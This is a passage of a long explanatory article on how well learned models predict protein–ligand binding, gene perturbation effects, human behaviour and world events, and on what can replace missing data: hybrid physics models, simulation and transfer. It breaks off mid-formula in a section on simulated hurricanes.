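AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a protein alone. Most drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that fit into a pocket on a protein. Newer programs, including AlphaFold 3, predict the structure of the protein and ligand together, which is called co-folding. Co-folding has no equivalent of the billions of related sequences, so these programs depend much more on the structures in the PDB.

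Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the ligands in a standard test within 2 ångströms (a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms) of their true position. The best earlier result was 38%. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the cases in that test closely resembled something in the training data.

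A larger test, Runs N' Poses, uses 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the programs' training data ended in September 2021. It compares each structure with the most similar training case, multiplying the percentage of the pocket that matches by the percentage overlap between the ligands in shape and chemical features. If the pocket matches by 80% and the ligand by 60%, the similarity is 48%.

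All four programs tested, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. Each program modelled at least 90% of the pockets well, so the proteins were not the main problem. The unfamiliar cases were also not inherently harder, because a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a pocket, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases when given the pocket's true shape. In practice, nobody has that shape before the experiment. On familiar cases, copying the ligand's position from the nearest training example was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

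Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, so more of the test cases resembled its training data, but it was no better on the cases that remained unfamiliar. Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. The programs did better on ligands that occur in many different proteins, such as the helper molecules that enzymes use, even when the combination of protein and ligand was new. New PDB entries are not spread evenly across proteins. The largest group of related cases in Runs N' Poses consists of 171 structures of a single coronavirus protein with different small molecules attached.

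### Destroying the pocket

If a program has learned why a ligand binds, destroying the pocket should change its prediction. Masters and colleagues tried this with an enzyme called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed every amino acid in contact with the ATP in three ways:

- They replaced each one with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that held the ATP in place.
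- They replaced each one with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of dissimilar shape and chemical properties.

With glycine, all four programs in this study still predicted that ATP would bind in much the same way, although the positive charges that had attracted it were gone. With phenylalanine, some predictions shifted, but two programs still placed the ATP entirely inside the blocked pocket. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

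CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on a protein–drug pair that was not, and three of the four programs gave similar results. They then altered 285 more complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. With every type of alteration, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The program's confidence score was of little use in detecting this.

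Masters and colleagues conclude that the programs recognize patterns in the protein as a whole instead of working out the forces between atoms. That is probably right, but the training data would have made the forces hard to learn. The PDB records complexes that formed, so it contains hardly any examples of a ligand failing to bind, and a co-folding program has to put the ligand somewhere. The programs did respond when the researchers made a sugar molecule progressively less able to bind. Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first change, and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

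### New molecules in a familiar pocket

Learned models did better in a later test by Kim and colleagues, who had unpublished laboratory structures of 551 small molecules bound to Mac1, another coronavirus protein. In the 489 structures that were clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend on how closely a molecule resembled those in its training data.

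This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, but the two tests measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared only the molecules, while Škrinjar and colleagues also compared the pockets and how each molecule sat in its pocket. As many as 326 structures of Mac1 with other molecules were public before the programs' training cutoff, and most of the new molecules belonged to four structural families. Many of the new molecules may therefore have bound to Mac1 in much the same way as molecules in those earlier structures.

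AlphaFold 3 also did poorly when the protein changed shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop of the protein swings open by about 8 ångströms, and it predicted none of these openings. It still placed many ligands correctly in proteins whose shape it got wrong, which is enough for a chemist who only needs to know how the ligand sits in the protein.

A chemist choosing which molecules to make needs to know whether they will bind at all. Kim and colleagues tested how well programs predict this, using 2,340 molecules that earlier docking searches had picked for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. The table gives the chance that a program scores a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one. Guessing would give 50%.

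| Protein | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | about 71% | about 71% | 46% |

Kim and colleagues point out that the comparison favours docking, because docking had selected these molecules. Even so, AlphaFold 3's confidence score, which wasn't designed for this purpose, was nearly useless for two of the three proteins. Despite its crude physics, docking did as well as or better than the newer programs on two of the three, and it runs about ten thousand times faster.

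### Predicting what a gene does

Models of cells fit the definition of a world model better than AlphaFold does, and *Lingshu-Cell* (2026) uses the term "cellular world model". The state is the cell's gene expression, meaning how many RNA copies it has made of each gene. The action, or perturbation, is to turn a gene up or down, usually with the gene-editing technology CRISPR, or to add a drug. The model predicts the resulting expression. Measuring RNA in this way destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure the same cell before and after the perturbation and have to compare groups of cells instead.

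Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven neural networks on this task. Five were foundation models, pretrained on the gene expression of millions of cells. The main dataset came from an earlier team's experiment, which increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The networks trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

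The researchers compared the seven networks with a rule that needs no training on gene pairs. The rule adds the effects of turning up each gene separately, measured on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A raises the expression of a third gene by 2, and turning up gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts that turning up both will raise it by 3. The error was the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and measured expression across the 1,000 most active genes. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the rule.

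Adding effects can never predict an interaction, where two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, so a good network might have done better there. About 4% of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene showed an interaction. None of the networks found these interactions better than a second rule, which always predicts no change.

In another test, on three datasets from two kinds of cell, the networks had to predict the effect of turning down genes that were not perturbed in their training data. None consistently beat a baseline that predicted the average expression across all the training perturbations, whichever gene was turned down. *Systema* reports similar results for three networks on ten datasets, and *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025)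 also describes a simple method that beat the best networks.

A simple linear model in the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did consistently beat the average after learning from perturbations of the same genes in a different kind of cell. Learning from millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. Data from such cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not why. If gene C switches on both A and B, the two will rise and fall together, but turning down A will not affect B. A network cannot learn this from recordings of undisturbed cells.

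### What the average cannot predict

Predicting the average response doesn't help a researcher choose which of a thousand genes to turn down, because the prediction is the same for all of them. Its error is small largely because most genes barely respond to most perturbations. A network that ranked the thousand genes correctly but exaggerated their effects could have a larger error and still be far more useful. As in the gridworld, a model's total error can differ from its error on the predictions that matter for the decision.

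Some researchers have therefore disputed the measures used in these comparisons. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out". But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried other measures, including how well the predicted changes correlated with the real ones, and the overall result was the same. For most genes, three of the networks in their study predicted the same expression whatever the perturbation, so they could not have ranked perturbations either.

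The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, tried to settle such questions with a public competition, the Virtual Cell Challenge. For the 2025 contest, it reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), teams could train on 150 of these perturbations, and the final test used 100 others. One of the three measures was the average error across all genes. Another was whether the predicted effect of each perturbation was closer to its own true effect than to the true effects of the other perturbations, which is closer to what a researcher choosing between genes needs.

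Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the entries did worse than the baseline on average error. The scoring did not penalize this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. They also found that a team could raise its score for telling perturbations apart by exaggerating every predicted change. The winning team, from the company BioMap, found that neural networks alone did not reliably beat simple statistics, so it gave its network those statistics as inputs. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that the company came 15th with a type of model first described in 1970.

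According to the Arc Institute, entrants improved at telling perturbations apart and at finding which genes respond. But the scoring makes it hard to say how much this would help in a laboratory.

### The first models to beat the average

The 2026 task was harder. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They received measurements of the unperturbed cells but none of the perturbed ones, and could train on any other data they had. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. Its headline says that the top seven teams all looked to real experiments for their answers.

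Illumina credits its win to a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines. Its announcement does not compare its predictions with a simple average, so the win shows that they were better than competitors' predictions, but not how good they were.

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on 564 million cell measurements and then on experiments with 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. In 32 tests on held-out data, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, measured by how well predicted changes in gene expression correlate with real ones. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%. These figures come from CellGemma's developers.

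CellGemma predicts how a particular cell's response will differ from the average, so it does not have to learn the average itself. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* credits the result partly to this choice, and to treating each gene as a single unit and supplying background on drugs and proteins. Illumina gives more of the credit to its data. Both developers had large new datasets and new methods, so their results do not show how much the data and the methods each contributed.

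The developers also used CellGemma to choose compounds that might increase the amount of a certain protein on the surface of thyroid cancer cells, so that engineered immune cells could find and kill the cancer. The model screened 15,000 compounds, and the researchers tested some of its suggestions in the laboratory, using only compounds that had not appeared in its data. Some of these raised the amount of the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer, although the effect varied between cell lines. This was a practical success for a model that misses half the signal. How much the model helped depends on how many compounds would have worked if an experienced biologist had chosen them.

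### More cells or different experiments

Biohub (2026), a research organization, argues that an accurate model of the cell needs orders of magnitude more data than exist. Biohub and its partners have committed a total of $1.8 billion to building such data, according to its *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). Organizations that generate data have an interest in calling data the bottleneck, but the results for gene perturbation partly support the claim.

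The number of cells in a dataset is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. The Arc Institute's 300,000 cells in 2025 covered only 300 perturbations of one kind of cell, and another thousand cells for each perturbation would mostly have made known averages more precise. Tahoe Therapeutics plans a dataset of 120 million cells covering 225,000 combinations of a drug and a patient's cells, or about 530 cells for each. That is a large gain in variety, but humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form nearly 200 million pairs even within one cell type. The leukaemia dataset covered 124 pairs. Experiments will never cover the rest, so a model has to predict most combinations from those already measured, and the 2025 networks did that less accurately than adding together the separate effects of each gene.

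Measurement quality also limits what a model can learn. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, describes a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, in which accuracy fell predictably as measurements became noisier. Many current methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. If a method captures 40% of them, a gene will look inactive in 36% of the cells that contain two copies of its RNA. Averaging over more cells corrects this for the group but does not recover what was missed in each cell. According to the company, better measurements may therefore help more than additional cells when a model has to represent individual cells accurately.

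Predictions of gene perturbation were limited mainly by a lack of the right kind of data, since data on hundreds of millions of undisturbed cells could not replace experiments in which somebody changed a gene. Predicting how small molecules bind seems to be limited by both data and methods. Boltz-2's extra structures did not help with unfamiliar cases, and docking shows that chemists already know some of the physics missing from the learned models. Škrinjar and colleagues expect progress to require both more varied data and better model designs.

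Some of the missing experiments may be impossible. The Arc Institute's examples are rare cells, cells that do not multiply outside the body, diseased cells that change when grown in a dish, and tissues that depend on their surroundings. A model would be most valuable for these, because it could apply what it learned from cells that laboratories can grow. But the Challenge can score predictions only for cells that the Arc Institute could perturb and measure, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model predicts cells that nobody can test.

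## How well do learned models predict people?

People are easier to study than cells in one respect, because researchers can ask them questions. But some of the information a model would need about people isn't in any record, and people can change their behaviour in response to a prediction.

### Four obstacles

People's intentions are often hidden. Two people selling identical houses at the same asking price may differ only in the lowest offer they would accept, which neither has a reason to reveal. A model with complete data on the houses but none on these minimums will predict the same sale for both.

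If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check its forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. A 70% forecast for a one-time event, such as Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, can't be checked this way because there is only one outcome.

People also react to predictions. Suppose drivers normally wait 20 minutes to cross a bridge, and the wait falls by a minute for every 50 cars that stay away. A traffic app starts publishing forecasts, and each minute of predicted delay leads 20 drivers to take another route. If the app predicts 20 minutes, 400 drivers avoid the bridge and the wait is only 12 minutes. A forecast of about 14.3 minutes would come true, but calculating that number requires data on how drivers respond to the forecasts, which traffic records from before the app existed don't contain.

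A change of policy can have a similar effect, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. Past records might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, so a government might try to create jobs by letting prices rise. But the pattern may depend on the price rises being unexpected. An employer who sees the price of its product go up may think demand has grown and hire more workers. If prices rise every year, employers and workers come to expect the increases and build them into wages, and the extra hiring stops. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. A model fitted to records from the old policy may forecast well while that policy lasts but be useless for predicting the effects of a new one.

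In the invasion example from Understanding AI, spies could find missing facts about the present but could not find out how such a war unfolds. The defenders would also change their plans if they learned of a prediction.

### Thirteen thousand facts about each family

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well detailed records of individual lives can predict life outcomes. Their Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Over nine years, researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes, which produced 12,942 variables about each family.

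The organizers also gave entrants six outcomes at age 15 for half the families. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted or the main carer had lost a job or joined a training scheme. In all, 160 teams tried to predict the same outcomes for the remaining families, many of them using machine learning. The organizers scored each outcome with

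R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect set of predictions has an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller.

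The organizers compared these results with a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a closely related one, measured at age nine. This model was only slightly less accurate than the best entries and beat many of the others.

The teams used different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The entries all tended to miss the same cases, such as children with unusually high or low grades and families who were evicted. Their agreement was not evidence that they were right, just as agreement between networks that share a mistaken assumption is not.

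Salganik and colleagues asked why the families were so hard to predict when researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the same data. One possibility is that social scientists understand child development poorly. Another is that prediction is the wrong test of understanding, since a researcher can describe the wealth gap between Black and white Americans accurately without being able to predict any one person's wealth. A third is that existing theories are right but incomplete, because they lack an explanation of why lives are unpredictable, like the one chaos provides for the weather.

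The low scores could have several causes. The teams had about six times as many variables as families with known outcomes. Even if none of the variables were related to a child's grades, about 130 would appear to be related in a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Data on more families would reduce that problem, but it would not supply facts that the study never recorded or that the organizers withheld for privacy, such as genes and location. No data from the first nine years could include an accident at age 12. In a 2024 paper, Ian Lundberg and colleagues described interviewing 40 of the families at length. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

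The Challenge covered only six outcomes in one study, so other outcomes may be easier to predict. But it shows that thousands of variables about each person are not enough by themselves to make predictions accurate.

### Predicting a group without predicting its members

Poor predictions for individuals can still add up to a good prediction for a group. Suppose each of 10,000 commuters independently has a 30% chance of carrying an umbrella, and nothing in the data distinguishes one commuter from another. The best guess for any one of them is "no umbrella", which is wrong 30% of the time. But the number of commuters carrying umbrellas will be between 2,900 and 3,100 about 97% of the time. A total like this is enough for a city deciding how many emergency homes to build, but not for a social worker choosing which family to visit.

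The total is predictable only because the commuters decide independently. If they all hear the same storm warning, 9,000 of them may bring umbrellas. Such shared reactions are common in elections, bank runs and wars, where forecasters usually want to predict what the group will do.

### Simulating people from interviews

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and researchers now use them to imitate survey respondents. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer other questions as that person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the original result was that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately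 as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The table shows how often each method matched a person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
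| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 69.4 by 79.5 gives 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. The share of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency that the model closed is more informative. The model closed half of the gap when given the interview, and two thirds when given the interview and the other survey answers.

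The interviews seem to help partly because they include information that demographic facts don't. They contained the answer to about one question in ten, and for about four in ten they contained something from which the model could infer it. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. A conventional method that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions scored 72.6%, about the same as the best simulation. Unlike that method, the language model can attempt questions that nobody in the study has answered.

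The interviews did not improve predictions of how people played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulations had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, and people who repeated the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

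Simulations that are fairly accurate for individuals can still misrepresent the group. When the model was given the interview and survey answers, its simulated answers varied 13% less than the real ones. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was also too high, at 0.38 in the simulations compared with 0.26 among the participants. A campaign that relied on these simulations would overestimate how well voters' ideology predicts their attitudes.

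Some researchers predict the answers of groups directly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop. On questions held back from familiar kinds of survey, it put about 4.5% of people in the wrong answer category on average, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. Using the national result for every group gave an error of 5.6%, so most of the accuracy did not require modelling the groups. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the smaller model.

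### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting what people think now is different from predicting what would change their minds. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the second kind of prediction in 2024, using 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, one group might read an argument for a policy while another reads something else, and both then say whether they support it. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

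The researchers had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate how Americans would respond to each version, and they calculated the effects from its answers. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as that of human forecasters. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, the revised paper published in Nature in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized their results.

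This is strong evidence that a model can predict average responses to new messages, at least in surveys. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect. In five other experiments, the effects predicted by Park and colleagues' best simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who relied on such a prediction would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

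*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states another objection in its title. A large language model (LLM) may know that cyclists support a new cycle lane more than drivers do, and reproduce both groups' answers exactly, without knowing whether lending drivers a bicycle would change their minds. Recordings of undisturbed cells are weak evidence of what a gene does for the same reason. The objection applies to inferring from realistic survey answers that a model can predict effects. It has less force against Hewitt's study, which compared predicted effects with measured ones, although those were mostly effects on what people said, not on what they later did.

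In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur, a model of individual behaviour, in Nature. They built it by further training an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than established psychological models did. The team also reported good results on some altered and unfamiliar tasks.

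Centaur receives a text description of an experiment and predicts a person's choices one at a time. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), which disputes that such a model applies to every domain, explains that each prediction uses the instructions and all the choices so far. In the main test, the earlier choices were the person's real ones, so Centaur was predicting a single step ahead. A low one-step error does not guarantee an accurate rollout, in which the model predicts from its own earlier choices. Centaur was also run this way in a few tasks.

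Most of the criticism concerns whether Centaur explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition and points out that the same method could fit data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can give the same answers through entirely different processes. Someone who only wants to predict choices in familiar experiments can reasonably ignore this criticism. It matters more for predicting how people will behave under a new policy, because a model that has learned only the pattern of past choices can't be used to work out which parts of that pattern will continue under the policy. The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law had the same limitation.

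### How AI forecasters do in contests

Forecasting contests on world events are a more open test than laboratory games because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. This also keeps information about the outcome from leaking into the test, which can happen when models are tested on past events, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Like other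 AI forecasters, these programs use language models to search for news and data, estimate how often similar events have happened, and adjust that estimate for the present case.

The Cup's human entrants may not have been the best available. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate Metaculus contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still each scored higher than every program.

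The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion. The institute found no statistically significant difference between the scores of several AI systems and those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

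Together, these results show that programs can predict many short-term political and economic events about as well as skilled human forecasters, though none proves that programs are better than the best people. For such questions, Lee's 2023 claim that predicting other people's behaviour was far beyond computers is no longer true. But programs and people may both still be far less accurate than an important decision requires.

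### What the contests leave out

Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are also mostly short-term. Capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked their predictions over several years.

Most contest questions are also about what will happen, while a decision-maker needs to know what will happen after each possible action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

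Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead someone choosing an action. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election, and will stay that way whoever wins. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a bad economy and 20% of the time in a good one. A perfect forecaster would then put the chance of a bad economy next year at 80% if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition ruins the economy, although in this example the election has no effect on it.

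The forecaster can avoid this mistake by comparing only cases with the same economy before the election. Other causes, such as a war, may also affect both the vote and the economy. Ten such causes, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI could make a forecast for every combination, which no human team would attempt. The comparison would still be wrong if the list left out an important cause, and the forecaster can't rerun the election to check.

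The institute is therefore testing forecasts of this kind in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure what that decision caused. They can then check the forecasts against the measured effects, though only for a simulated society whose rules programmers wrote. They cannot learn from the game whether skill at forecasting it carries over to real governments, whose citizens can read the forecast and change their minds.

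## What can replace missing data?

When measurements are missing, a modeller can sometimes get the same information from a physical law, a simulator or data about something similar. If none of these contains it, somebody has to run an experiment.

### Known laws with learned corrections

A hybrid model uses written equations for what people already know and a neural network for the rest. Suppose a programmer wants to predict how a table-tennis ball falls. In a fiftieth of a second, gravity alone would add 0.196 metres a second to its speed. If films show that a ball falling at 4 metres a second gains only about 0.16, the network has to learn only the difference of about 0.04, and similar corrections at other speeds. It needs fewer films because it doesn't have to learn gravity, and the gravity part stays right at heights that nobody filmed. The learned part is still only as good as the films,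 so it will be wrong for a ball falling in front of a fan if none of the films included one.

Google's weather and climate model NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver with a neural network. The solver uses equations to calculate how the air's motion, temperature and moisture change. From time to time, the network corrects the result for processes that the equations leave out or that are too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. Hakim and Agrawal explain that the network learns by reducing forecast errors measured against ERA5. The whole model is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change anywhere in it would alter the forecast. Training can therefore trace a forecast error back through the equations to the corrections that contributed to it.

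A physical law can also rule out mistakes without any data. Hakim and Agrawal used a version of NeuralGCM in which the total mass of dry air cannot change. But the equations don't help with anything smaller than the spacing between grid points, which was about 300 kilometres in this version. When the model forecast 2022's Hurricane Fiona, the lowest pressure at the storm's centre stayed between 976 and 990 hectopascals. The actual lowest pressure was 930 to 935, so the real storm was much stronger than the forecast one.

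When Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues introduced NeuralGCM in Nature in 2024, they acknowledged that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The laws of motion will be the same in a hotter world, so the learned corrections are presumably the weak point, because they were learned from the climate of recent decades.

Written equations can also be incomplete. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that scientific simulators often diverge from experiments because real processes have complications that nobody programmed. Yang expects models that learn directly from experiments to capture more of these complications, but training them requires experimental data.

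### Practising in many simulated worlds

Sim-to-real transfer means applying what a program learned in a simulator to the real world. The simulator never matches reality exactly, so engineers often vary its settings widely enough that reality should fall within the range.

OpenAI did this in 2019 with the robot hand that Lee mentioned. Its researchers trained a network to handle a simulated Rubik's Cube, starting with one fixed set of conditions. Whenever the network did well enough, the program widened the range of cube sizes, friction and other properties. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust its movements to how the cube had responded.

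The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts, but in only 20% when the scramble was as hard as possible. An ordinary program computed which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube measured the angles of the faces, so the network only had to learn how to handle the cube.

This method replaces an exact measurement with a range. If the real friction is 0.8 and the simulator covered every value from 0.5 to 1.5, nobody has to measure it. But the programmer still has to know that friction matters, just as Lee's rocket engineers have to know that fuel can slosh.

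World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how to turn a real task into simulated practice for a robot. The company records the robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and reconstructs them as a simulation. It then varies the clutter, lighting, physics and camera position to produce thousands of versions. World Labs reports that robots learned complex handling tasks this way with "zero real-world training data", and that simulated tests predicted which control programs would do better on real hardware.

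These are a company's early results, and the "zero" applies only to training the control program. Building the simulation still required recordings of a real robot and real objects. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that "simulation isn’t an alternative to collecting data from the real world", but World Labs' method gets much more practice out of each recording.

### Half an hour with a real robot

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) investigated how much real data a robot needs to correct what it learned in a simulator. They trained world models in simulation for two tasks with a robot arm, including putting a peg in a hole, and two walking tasks with a four-legged robot. They deliberately included mistakes and recoveries in the simulated practice, because a planner tends to exploit a model's errors wherever the training data is sparse.

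On the real robots, the researchers retrained only the part of the model that predicts what an action will do, and froze the parts that summarize sensor readings and judge how good a situation is. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, this improved performance substantially, while other adaptation methods improved it little or made it worse.

The frozen parts could stay unchanged because they only have to rank situations correctly for the planner. A peg close to the hole is better than one far away, both in the simulator and in reality, even if the exact scores are wrong. But how far the peg moves when the arm pushes it depends on real friction and motors. Levy and colleagues therefore used their scarce real data to correct the errors most likely to affect the robot's choices.

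### Borrowing from more plentiful data

A model can also transfer what it learned from plentiful data to a task with little data. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues described in 2025, follows LeCun's proposal to predict summaries instead of images. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting summaries of hidden parts. The researchers then trained a version for planning on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

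The general video shows how objects move, but not what happens when a robot's motors receive a particular command. The robot recordings supplied that information. A planner using the model then picked up and placed objects in laboratories that had contributed no training data, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. The researchers helped the planner by supplying pictures of intermediate steps, and the model was sensitive to the camera's position.

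Transfer worked much better here than in the gene experiments, where data from millions of undisturbed cells hardly helped. One likely reason is that internet videos, unlike the cell data, show many actions and their results, as when people push, lift or drop things.

Language models can also be a starting point. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes tests in five text-based environments, where a model predicts what happens after an action. In a simulated household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time after seeing three examples. Two much smaller models reached over 99% after further training on recorded interactions. They also reached about 98.6% in a simulated science laboratory, but about 70% in a set of text adventures.

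The researchers also had agents plan inside the models and then tried the plans in the original environments. In the more rule-bound environments, these plans succeeded more than 90% as often as plans made through direct interaction. In a simulated online shop, the ratio averaged about 70%, but it rose to nearly 100% when each session inside the model began with real observations from the shop.

A model can learn the few rules the household follows, and its accuracy there stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded attempts. The shop also depends on its stock of products, which nobody can infer from rules, and accuracy there was still improving at 70,000 attempts. In the world-model formula, further training improved *f*, while the real observations supplied missing facts about *s*.

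### Creating storms that never happened

To fill gaps in the record of extreme storms, Hakim and Agrawal started from ordinary hurricanes. One of these, Fiona, travelled north over the Atlantic to Canada. They looked for a small change to the weather two days earlier that would have made Fiona turn west and strike the East Coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

A program adjusted the starting weather 1,000 times, each time using NeuralGCM to calculate which changes would reduce this total:

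(forecast at the target − desired value)² + α × (average squared change to the starting weather) + penalty for sudden changes in the first hour

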